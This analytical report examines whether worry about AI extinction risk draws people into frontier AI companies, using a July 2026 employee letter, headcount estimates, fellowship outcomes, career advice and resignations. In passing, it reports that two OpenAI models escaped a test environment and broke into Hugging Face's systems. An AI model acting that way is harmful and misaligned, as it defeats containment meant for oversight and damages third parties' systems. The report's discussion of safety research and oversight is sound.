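The open question is probably better for explaining careers, because a worry that makes someone change jobs is likely to come to mind without prompting. Whichever question is used, frontier staff and the pool have to answer the same one, since comparing frontier staff on one question with academics on the other could produce almost any result. If 3.4% of the pool names existential risk as its main worry, a company would have a selection ratio of 4 when about 12% of its recruits do the same. If the test is instead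 a probability of at least 10%, the share needed is the 80% or so worked out earlier.

### How many frontier employees signed the July 2026 statement

No comparable survey of frontier employees seems to be public. The nearest substitute is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the pace of AI development that came out on 28 July. A copy of the list saved that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, the same total given in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Of all 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names. The total had risen to 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

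Converting these counts into rates requires each company's headcount, and the estimates differ widely. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart last updated in May 2026, gives around 3,000 employees for Anthropic. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026) gives 4,747 in June. Andrew Trask, whose figures appear in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found 5,567 on LinkedIn on the day of the letter. The LinkedIn figure is probably too high, because Anthropic had been growing quickly and yet its stock-market filing two months later gave only about 5,300, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

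OpenAI's headcount is less certain. Trask found 10,473 people on LinkedIn, but Tetley (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in March that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. If it hired at a steady pace, it had roughly 6,100 in late July.

| Company | Signatories, first count | Headcount used | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 3,000 (estimate for May) | 17.8% |
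| Anthropic | 533 | 4,747 (estimate for June) | 11.2% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 (LinkedIn, July) | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500 (report from March) | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 6,100 (assuming steady hiring) | 5.4% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 (LinkedIn, July) | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (DeepMind, LinkedIn, July) | 1.9% |
| Google | 191 | 190,000 (the whole company, roughly) | 0.1% |

Google's signing rate changes almost twentyfold depending on whether the denominator is DeepMind's staff or the whole company, and neither is right. The list gives the employer of nearly all 191 Google signatories simply as "Google", and at least one of them is a security officer for Google Cloud's media customers. Dividing 191 by DeepMind's staff therefore overstates the share of DeepMind employees who signed. Dividing by the whole company includes many people who have nothing to do with frontier models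 and may never have heard of the letter. Meta has the same problem, with 62 signatories from a workforce in the tens of thousands.

The ranking of the companies is more certain than their signing rates, because Anthropic's lowest figure is above OpenAI's highest, and OpenAI's lowest is above Google's. If signing reflects worry at all, worried people may be choosing Anthropic over its rivals, as Coxon did. That would not necessarily mean that worry brought them into the industry.

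The headcounts also include employees in every role. Anthropic's signatories include a recruiter and an account executive, and OpenAI's include a labour economist. A rate for researchers and engineers alone would be more useful, but more than half of the named signatories give no job title or only a vague one, such as "Member of Technical Staff". The more specific titles show that concern about the pace of AI extends beyond safety teams, since several of OpenAI's signatories work on pretraining, including the lead for its pretraining systems.

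### What a signature measures

The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People could sign without believing that AI might kill everyone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause" but want one to be possible if it is ever necessary.

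Mowshowitz thinks the organisers deliberately left the wording about existential risk vague so that people with different fears could sign, and that this was wise. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as likely to be fatal. He complained that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean AI models breaking out of their test environments, while a signatory could take it to mean machines replacing humanity. This vagueness makes the letter a poor measure of how worried its signatories are.

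The comments that signatories left show a wide range of views, which the number of signatures doesn't reflect. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a deadly race and must slow down to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite international ban on AI development might become necessary. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures".

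Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI could also sign the letter without defying their employers, since both companies endorsed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. An employee who wasn't especially worried might have signed because the boss had. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was not among the prominent signatories, which may account for some of the gap between the two companies. Some worried people, meanwhile, will have refused to sign because they found the text too weak, and others will have missed the letter.

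The letter's timing may also have affected how many employees signed it. Shortly before the letter came out, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that the incident seems to have caused widespread alarm inside the labs. If the letter had come out in June instead of July, fewer of the same employees might have signed it, and any extra signatures in July don't show why those people took the job.

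A few comments bear on motives. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind wrote that he had dedicated his career to AGI safety because he believes that very capable AI could go very well or very badly. This is a clear case of concern leading someone into AI, though into safety work. Matthew Rahtz, also at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating what AI models can do. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wishes they were harder. Rahtz and Penington sound more like people whose concern grew on the job. There are only about 70 comments, all from people who chose to write one, so we can't tell from them whether concern more often comes before the job or grows during it.

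### What happens when a letter asks for more

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a much stronger statement. It called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe (*What open letters have been written about AI safety?*). Its supporters included Nobel laureates and former members of Congress, but SiliconANGLE (2025) noted only two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic among them at the launch.

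The number did not rise much. The Future of Life Institute has counted six current staff of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind among the signatories, but none of the three companies' leaders. It found nobody from Meta or xAI. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese AI developer z.AI (also known as Zhipu), did sign.

Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and kept growing, so the six who signed the October statement were at most 0.6% of its staff. The July 2026 letter had nearly ninety times as many signatures from Anthropic. The company had grown in the meantime, and the Hugging Face break-in had frightened people, but neither plausibly explains more than part of the difference. The October statement would have stopped much of these companies' main work, and their employees had good reason to expect their managers to dislike it.

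In 2023, leaders of AI companies also signed a letter that would not restrict their work and mostly did not sign one that would have paused it. Hardly any of them except Musk signed the call for a six-month pause that March. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement, reproduced by Time, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement demanded no restrictions. Senior people also signed a 2026 request for tools, which did not mention extinction.

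Whether people sign therefore depends heavily on a letter's demands. Many people who fear superintelligence think that a ban is unworkable or that their own company is the best hope, so the October figures don't show that 99% of Anthropic's staff are calm. The 533 figure is also not a count of people who think they may be building something lethal. Neither letter can be used to calculate a selection ratio. Only employees of frontier companies could sign the July letter, so we can't know what share of comparable researchers elsewhere would have signed it. Academics could sign the October statement, but signing required frontier employees, unlike professors, to oppose their own employer's plans, so the two groups' signing rates aren't directly comparable.

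### What insiders say about their colleagues

The most direct testimony came in September 2026, in the exchange after Coxon's resignation. Hubinger gave his own estimate of more than 10% and wrote of himself and his colleagues that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Marks wrote that AI developers think extinction or something similarly bad is possible within the next few years. VandeHei and Allen wrote that the dozens of people inside AI companies they had been talking to for months sounded increasingly alarmed.

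Hubinger and Marks's accounts are worth taking seriously because both men hear what colleagues say in private, and they wrote under their own names while still employed. But "could" can mean a 1% chance or a 50% one, and only Hubinger gave a number, which was his own estimate. Both also lead safety teams, so the colleagues they know best are people the company hired to think about how AI might go wrong. Someone who runs a sales team might have described the company quite differently.

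The July letter gives some support to Marks's remark that senior employees are generally more concerned. About 4% of employees across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, according to Trask's figures, and Mowshowitz observes that far more than 4% of the best-known people did. But he also thinks the organisers concentrated on well-known people, which would produce the same pattern even if senior and junior staff were equally worried.

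Anthropic's growth shows how a gap in worry about AI risk between senior and junior staff could arise without anybody changing their mind. The company grew from about 940 employees to about 5,300 in 21 months, so at least four in five arrived after 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the first 940 were worried but only 10% of later recruits were. If everyone stayed, 19% of the company would be worried, but a veteran who mostly talked to other veterans would find most of them worried. Worry could then have been a strong reason to join in the early years and a weak one since. But one could just as easily invent figures in which the gap arises because long service makes people worried.

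### What it would take to measure the selection ratio

Calculating a real selection ratio requires data on how worried people were about AI risk, and when they expected AGI, before any of them joined a frontier company, as well as data on who later joined and who didn't. No published data set combines all of this.

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed their respondents in mid-2024, before most of Anthropic's present staff had joined, so a follow-up could help show whether people worried about existential risk were more likely to join frontier companies. If the team still knows who gave which answer, and if the respondents agreed, it could look up where each of them works now. But only 126 respondents to the open question named existential risk. If 5% of all those who answered that question had since joined frontier companies, which is surely optimistic, a selection ratio of 1 would mean about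 6 joiners among the 126, and a ratio of 2 would mean about 12. With numbers that small, it would be hard to tell the two ratios apart.

The AI Impacts survey would be better suited to this, despite the faults of its question, because it splits researchers into two groups of similar size. If 5% of its 2,778 respondents, or about 139 people, had joined frontier companies, a ratio of 1 would divide them roughly evenly between worried and unworried. A ratio of 2 would mean about 93 worried joiners and 46 unworried ones, far too large a difference to attribute to chance. AI Impacts also asked when respondents expected various AI milestones, so an investigator could compare worried and unworried people with similar expectations, but nobody appears to have done either analysis.

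Frontier companies could collect better data at little expense. They could ask everyone who receives a job offer one anonymous question about extinction before they decide, then compare those who accept with those who decline. Those who decline would make a good comparison group because the company wanted to hire them too. The survey would still miss people who never applied, whether because worry put them off or because nobody had suggested such a job to them. No company seems to have published a survey like this.

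## How worried people are recruited, and what that does to the field

A student who starts to worry about AI can join a university reading group, get free career advice, spend three months on a paid fellowship and then apply for a job at a frontier company. People who share the worry run the groups and fellowships and give the advice. If worry draws people into these companies, this route is one place where the effect should be visible.

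The route into the field isn't very orderly. An organisation called Kairos supports most of the university groups, but nobody seems to have published how many of their members later take jobs in AI. Few people move from one fellowship to another. Of 647 people who had taken part in any of nine AI safety fellowships by 2025, only 80, or 12%, had done another one beforehand.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. They examine its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argue that its moral convictions and its claims to knowledge have merged. If they are right, joining a reading group could lead people both to worry about AI and to help build it, since members learn the arguments for worry, come to see AGI as closer and make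 friends who know about job openings.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

Worried people deciding whether to apply can read *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers. The nonprofit revised the review substantially in 2024, after a year of events that made it more concerned about such jobs, but its overall answer is still "it's complicated".

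80,000 Hours recommends some jobs at leading AI companies in safety research, governance, safety policy and information security, because people in them can reduce AI risk even if their employer is increasing it overall. But it thinks the vast majority of jobs at these companies, including sales and communications, mainly speed up progress towards AI that could transform the world. It advises against taking those jobs unless you trust the company's leaders a great deal. The earlier version of this advice, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, said that "many roles" had high potential for reducing risk, which the 2024 version changed to "some roles".

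Someone who followed this advice would be unlikely to end up in Coxon's job, since 80,000 Hours thinks scaling up new models does the most to speed up AI development. The main loophole is career capital, its term for the skills, contacts and reputation that make a person more useful later. A worried person could take a somewhat harmful job now to do more good afterwards. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify almost anything, but doesn't rule it out.

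The review draws on three surveys of people 80,000 Hours regards as experts. For the one it published, *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities, and 11 replied. One wrote that there was no plan for stopping AGI from destroying the world, so it was unacceptable to publish advances or attract newcomers to the field. Another thought that people early in their careers should probably take a technical job at a lab if it suited them, because the good from what they learned would outweigh the harm from their junior work. A third thought that companies already had such strong incentives to do capabilities work that a few worried recruits would add very little.

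The eleven replies show that informed people who take the risk seriously disagree about whether the job is wrong, though such a small, hand-picked group can't show what most experts think. Many worried people may therefore not feel the reluctance that the economists' model predicts.

Two of the experts also warned that the job itself changes people. One said that staff at capabilities labs tend to hold, or come to hold, the view that alignment will be fairly easy. Coming to hold that view would make staff less worried about AI risk, which is the opposite of the change that could explain why some insiders are worried.

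The nonprofit discloses its own conflict of interest in a footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in the company. The advice does not read like promotion for Anthropic, but the connection is relevant when judging it.

### The dispute over the job board

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, and its listings have caused more anger than its advice. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticized the board because some of the jobs it hand-picked at AGI labs looked like lobbying or engineering support. A staff member replied that working at a lab could be the best step for some readers, even in a role outside safety.

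The argument resumed in mid-2024, after several of OpenAI's senior safety staff resigned and the public learned that the company had pressed departing employees not to criticise it. Critics wanted the job board to drop OpenAI altogether. The board's manager replied that a listing was not an endorsement, and that he had already limited OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work. The board has since adopted a policy of not posting capabilities jobs at frontier companies.

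I think there is a strong objection to listing a job at OpenAI on a board for doing good, even if the job itself is a good one. OpenAI is the most famous AI company in the world, so a person who could do valuable safety work there hardly needs a job board to find it. The people a listing sways are more likely to be undecided, and they may take the listing as a sign that the job is good.

Jobs of this kind still appear on such boards. In June 2026 the *Opportunities Board* of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, advertised a post at OpenAI forecasting catastrophic risks, at $325,000 a year. Some of the recruiting now also goes the other way, out of frontier companies. *What should you do next?*, published by 80,000 Hours, which is part of the same movement, advises people already at these companies on using their "rare expertise and influence". It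 cites Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### Where fellows go

MATS, the largest of the fellowships, pairs people who are new to AI safety research with established mentors for about three months. It had taken 446 fellows by early 2026. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made about 120 offers.

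The published outcomes show that most fellows stay in safety work, but not how they divide between companies, nonprofits, government and universities.

| Group | Counted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First four MATS cohorts, 72 respondents | Early to mid 2024 | 49% in alignment jobs, 29% doing alignment research independently, 1.4% in capabilities jobs |
| MATS spring 2024 extension | December 2024 | 33% independent, 22% doing a PhD, 6% at technical safety organisations, 17% without a job |
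| MATS alumni from before 2025 | 2025 | 80% in AI safety or security |
| Nine fellowships, over 600 alumni | Mid 2025 | About 4.5% at frontier companies, outside explicit safety teams |

Alongside the 80% figure, MATS reports that more than 200 alumni work at a group of organizations that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the AI Security Institute and several nonprofits. Because the total combines these employers, it doesn't show whether fellowships supply frontier companies. In the 2024 survey, MATS also counted people on company safety teams and people at nonprofits together under alignment.

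The 1.4% in capabilities work was a single person, and only 46% of alumni answered. People who had gone into capabilities work may have been the least keen to tell a safety programme about it. If one in ten of those who didn't reply had taken capabilities jobs, the true share would be about 6%. Two more alumni reported capabilities jobs after the cutoff. MATS lists one of the three jobs as on Anthropic's pretraining team and another as with startups meant to improve AI safety, so the category mixes very different kinds of work.

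The 4.5% estimate, about 30 people, is the most useful number here because it separates safety teams from everyone else. It is rough, though, because the person who made it worked quickly, with AI tools and a good deal of personal judgement, and "outside explicit safety teams" could cover information security as well as pretraining. We also can't tell whether 4.5% is high, because no one has counted how many equally able researchers who never did a fellowship took similar jobs.

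Many more MATS fellows want to join frontier companies than succeed in doing so. Fellows in one cohort put Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI at the top of their career interests. According to MATS, mentors thought 41% of the 56 fellows they assessed in winter 2023–24 could get an offer from a company's safety team. Yet most members of the spring 2024 extension were aiming for a frontier company, and by that December MATS had found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding. The number who join therefore understates how strongly these jobs attract worried people. 80,000 Hours has also heard of some companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try for other roles instead.

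But the fellowships are too small to account for much of the frontier workforce. If all 446 MATS fellows had joined Anthropic, they would make up about 8% of its roughly 5,300 employees. The 30 or so alumni outside safety teams are a tiny fraction of the people who build frontier models. If worry brings large numbers of people into capabilities work, most of them must enter it some other way.

Supporters of fellowships can argue that some leakage into capabilities work is tolerable if the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers still falls. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and fellowships add 500 people to each group. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. This argument assumes that the ratio is what matters. Someone who mainly wants AGI to arrive later would count the 500 extra capabilities researchers as a loss.

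MATS admissions data could show whether the fellowship makes people more likely to work at frontier companies. About 600 applicants reached the last stage in 2026, and roughly 480 got no offer. Comparing the careers of applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed out would separate the effect of the fellowship from the effect of already wanting such a job. It wouldn't isolate the effect of worry, since most applicants in both groups are presumably worried about AI risk.

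The records behind 80,000 Hours' *Fill out this census* may offer a similar opportunity. The census asked everyone interested in reducing AI risk to register, and many presumably did so before taking a job in AI. Estimates of the selection ratio lack evidence from that early. But the census doesn't count capabilities jobs as work that helps with existential risk, so anyone using it would have to find out separately who had gone into capabilities work.

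### Pulls other than worry

Pay is the most obvious incentive. A fellow receives $15,000 for 12 weeks, equivalent to $65,000 a year. The OpenAI post advertised in June 2026 paid five times that annual rate. Pay can also keep people in a job after they have begun to doubt it, particularly when the company releases their shares over several years.

There is some evidence that worried people would accept less pay. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni told MATS that they would have taken part without a stipend. But MATS is a short course that helps people get good jobs, and many people accept unpaid internships for similar reasons without being worried about AI.

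Companies also have far more computing power than anyone outside, models they haven't released, and colleagues who know how to train them. 80,000 Hours lists these as reasons safety work may go better there. The same advantages would attract an ambitious researcher who wasn't worried at all. Motives are often mixed within a single career plan. One respondent to the 2024 survey, who was about to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic, told MATS that the job would contribute to useful alignment work and give experience with frontier models. The respondent also mentioned "career capital, savings, etc."

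### How many people do safety work, and where

By September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations devoted to AI safety or on companies' safety teams, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 620 of them did technical research and 490 did policy, governance or advocacy. These totals come from web searches and organisations' own sites, with a lot of guessing about individual teams.

In that count, Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. The UK's AI Security Institute had 50, more than any single company. The four companies together employed about 15% of the technical safety staff counted, but only about 4% of those working in policy and governance.

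I would not put much weight on the 15%. Forty people is very few for a company of Anthropic's size that says safety is its purpose. If the four companies had 400 technical safety staff instead of 90, their share would be 43%. But the count also leaves out many academics and Chinese researchers who do similar work without calling it AI safety, and adding 400 of them would bring the share back down to 30%. There are also errors in the other direction, because the list includes one organisation twice and counts some people who work mostly on other things.

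Even an accurate count of job titles is an unreliable guide to what people do. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers developed it to make models do what people want, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Finding out whether a model deceives its users is still a different job from making the next model larger, but Kidd's point is that a worried person can choose the first and still help the company build frontier AI.

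### What gets studied, and who can speak

Frontier companies influence safety research well beyond their own staff. Some of their researchers are mentors at MATS, and in the last stage of selection, mentors rank the applicants who want to work with them. A company researcher can therefore help decide which newcomers enter the field and what they work on first. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 21 people said a reference from their mentor had helped their careers, and 24 credited the connections they had made. People starting their careers are unlikely to ignore a topic that their most useful referee cares about.

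According to Kidd, most of the field's money and people now go into building AI systems that can speed up alignment research, while keeping those systems under control. That plan suits frontier companies, which have the best models and want to improve them anyway. It may also be the best plan available, especially if AGI is only a few years away. Employers have mostly wanted people who run experiments within an existing line of research, and fewer who propose new ones. Someone who believes that safe AGI needs a different theory, or that nobody should build AGI, will find fewer well-paid jobs pursuing that view, though none of this shows that companies suppress other approaches.

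Several of the experts in *Anonymous advice* wanted capabilities research kept private, because published advances help every other developer. Academics can generally publish what they like, while company researchers need their employer's agreement. The employer can therefore keep capabilities advances private, but it can also withhold evidence that its own product is dangerous.

Criticising a frontier AI company can cost former staff money. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or disclosing that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry. Former employees often still own shares, and 80,000 Hours warns that this may make governments and independent testers hesitate to trust them. Fellows who hope to join a frontier company also have reason to be careful about criticising it, though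 it would be hard to measure any criticism they withhold.

Government bodies and nonprofits compete for the same people with less money. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had 31 technical staff in the 2025 count. A company could hire ten of them with little effect on its payroll, but METR would lose about a third of its technical staff. People also move in the other direction, as Leung did, and bring knowledge of the companies that outside testers would struggle to get otherwise.

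The best reply to these complaints is that companies pay for safety work that would not otherwise exist. Kidd gives an example that supports Anthropic's case for having frontier models: researchers could not run interesting experiments in which two models debate until the models were able to debate. He also thinks the field grew because the public could see what AI could do. A smaller, purer field in 2022 would have had fewer people to do safety work as well as fewer to corrupt.

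The strength of this reply depends on the kind of research. Kidd says that people outside the companies do excellent work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, using openly available models a little behind the frontier. He thinks that studying how a weak model can supervise a stronger one does need more capable systems. A worried researcher who wants to study supervision has a good reason to join a frontier company. The reason is weaker for interpretability, and the salary and colleagues may matter more in the decision to join.

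Company funding also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. OpenAI reportedly never gave its team for aligning superintelligence the computing power it had promised, and it dissolved the team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

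## Who leaves, who stays, and who changes their mind

The two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. By that August, about half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had left, so a survey of the remaining staff would have missed them.

### How departures reshape a company

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition model, in which people apply to organisations that suit them, organisations pick applicants who resemble the existing staff, and those who fit badly leave, so the workforce grows more alike over time. AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework* gives the example of a startup whose risk-loving engineers hire people like themselves. Cautious recruits leave within a year, and five years later the company can't find the careful people it needs.

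If the model holds for worry about AI, a company founded by worried people should keep attracting them, and one that turns towards commercial products should lose them. The evidence for the model is mixed. Schneider and three colleagues found in 1998 that managers in the same organisation had measurably similar personalities, but AURA Lab says such effects are often modest. In *Do People Make the Place?*, people who chose differently between job offers from two organisations differed in their need for achievement, but not in any other need measured.

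Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, warn that researchers can mistake the effects of occupation for the effects of personality. The same mistake is easy to make with AI companies. If an alignment team is full of people worried about AI risk, that may only be because the company hired alignment researchers.

Suppose a company hires 1,000 people, of whom 300 are worried about AI risk, from a pool in which 10% are worried. The selection ratio is about 3.9. Each year 30% of the worried staff and 10% of the rest leave, which multiplies the odds that a remaining employee is worried by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. After five years, 50 worried people and 413 others remain. Only 11% of the remaining staff are worried, so an investigator who calculated the selection ratio from them would get 1.1 and miss how strongly worry predicted who joined.

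But real companies keep hiring. If 30% of every intake is worried and the headcount multiplies by g each year, the odds that an employee is worried settle at

(0.3 / 0.7) × (g − 0.9) / (g − 0.7)

Staff growth therefore matters a great deal. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives figures from the data company Zeki on the growth rates of research and engineering staff. The table combines those rates with the invented hiring and leaving rates.

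| Growth per year | Company growing at that rate | Worried share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None of the three | 12.5% |
| 27% | Google DeepMind | 22% |
| 97% | OpenAI | 27% |
| 152% | Anthropic | 28% |

At Anthropic's pace of growth, the share of staff worried about AI risk stays close to the 30% among each group of new hires, even though worried staff leave three times as fast as their colleagues. Whom Anthropic hires has probably mattered much more so far than who leaves. Departures would matter more once growth slowed.

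### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, distinguished two responses to a declining organisation, leaving it (exit) and trying to change it by complaining (voice). Loyal members tend to stay and complain for longer.

Departures can make an organisation worse if the people who care most leave first. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, Hirschman thought Nigeria's railways did so badly against trucks because the businesses most likely to complain had switched to trucks, and losing their money mattered little to the subsidised railway. A frontier company that can easily replace its worried staff may be in a similar position, because it loses the employees most likely to object and can fill their jobs with people who object less.

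Coxon's resignation led others to speak out, at least at first. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", and Hubinger and Marks publicly backed much of his account while keeping their jobs. Hirschman described something similar in East Germany in 1989, where the flight of some citizens prompted protests by others who wanted to stay.

Anthropic's stock-market filing also provides for a class of shares for employees other than the founders. These shares carry votes on a limited set of matters but no financial rights.

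### Where prominent leavers went

| Person and former role | Left | Stated reason or circumstances | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, researcher at Google | May 2023 | To speak freely about AI's risks | Public warnings |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher at OpenAI | April 2024 | Thought OpenAI was close to AGI but not ready for it | Founded a nonprofit that forecasts AI |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist | May 2024 | Left amid disputes over safety | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
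| Jan Leike, co-leader of superalignment at OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Anthropic |
| John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder | August 2024 | Wanted to concentrate on alignment | Anthropic, then another AI startup |
| Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic | February 2026 | Pressure to set aside "what matters most" | Hoped to study poetry |
| Jacob Coxon, pretraining researcher at Anthropic | September 2026 | Companies racing to superintelligence | Left the industry |

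Three of these seven people, Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, joined or founded another frontier company. Adding the seven OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic makes it ten of fourteen. People who left a company over safety have therefore often gone on to build frontier AI elsewhere. A worried researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic changes the share of worried staff at each company, but not across the industry.

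The best evidence that worried people leave faster comes from Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. In Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, he estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at the company remained after a steady stream of departures during 2024. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". Based on the retention figures below, ordinary turnover would have removed about four people in eight months, rather than 14. However, this is one person's count, and he could not speak for everyone's reasons. Some of those who stayed had also moved to teams where they could do similar work.

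Sharma's case is harder to classify. He wrote in his letter, quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*, that the world is in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of interconnected crises. He was proud of his work at Anthropic, which included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. Fear of AI was clearly part of why he left, but he also seems to have wanted a different kind of life.

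Unlike Leike, Kokotajlo and Sharma, Coxon did capabilities work, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

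Paul Christiano left OpenAI and later returned. He led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021, then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and went on to advise the US government on testing AI models. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, and the foundation's safety and security committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the foundation's announcement says he will be a non-voting observer on it.

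Christiano had not stopped worrying. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he warned of a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control in the near future, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His return is a good example of worry drawing someone to a frontier company, though to oversee it rather than to build its models.

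### Ordinary turnover

Most people who leave frontier companies don't write a public letter. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many recruits were still at each company two years after joining. Zeki, whose figures Nolan reports, compared the number of researchers and engineers who joined with the number who left.

| Company | Still there after two years | Arrivals per departure |
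|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The arrivals figures partly reflect growth, since a company that doubles in size will have many arrivals for each departure even if its staff are unhappy. But the two sources agree reasonably well. SignalFire's estimates imply that about 11% of recruits leave Anthropic each year and 18% leave OpenAI. Zeki's ratios and average growth rates imply that Anthropic loses about 7% of the technical staff it had at the start of each year, and OpenAI about 21%.

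Neither source gives much evidence of how long people will stay at such young companies. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that Anthropic's and OpenAI's small headcounts and short histories make retention hard to assess. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, the investor Paul Kedrosky says the median Anthropic employee has worked there for roughly nine months. If he is right, the 80% figure describes an early group of recruits, and most of the current staff joined less than two years ago.

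SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. SignalFire credits Anthropic's culture, the autonomy it gives staff and the popularity of its products with developers, though Anthropic's reputation for safety might also explain some of the difference.

Recent departures from DeepMind also have many explanations besides fear of AI. Of the researchers and engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Five current and former employees told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to commercial products. The danger of AI was not among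 the main reasons the employees gave.

Famous resignations are therefore a very small and unusual sample. A company with 3,000 employees that loses 10% of them a year has 300 departures, and the public may hear about one or two. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares how much attention three resignation posts received. Coxon's passed 100 million views within days, while Leike's drew 6.1 million and Sharma's reached about 1 million in two days. He thinks public anger about data centres had made people more receptive to Coxon's post. A count of well-known resignations would suggest a surge of fear in 2026 even if worried people had been leaving at the same rate for years.

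### Whether the job changes people's minds

Schneider's model deals mainly with personality, which is fairly stable, whereas worry about AI is a belief and can change on the job. Such changes can hide attrition. In the invented company above, 210 worried people and 630 others remain after one year. If 42 of the 630 then start to worry, the worried share is back at 30%, and an annual survey that didn't track individuals would show no change.

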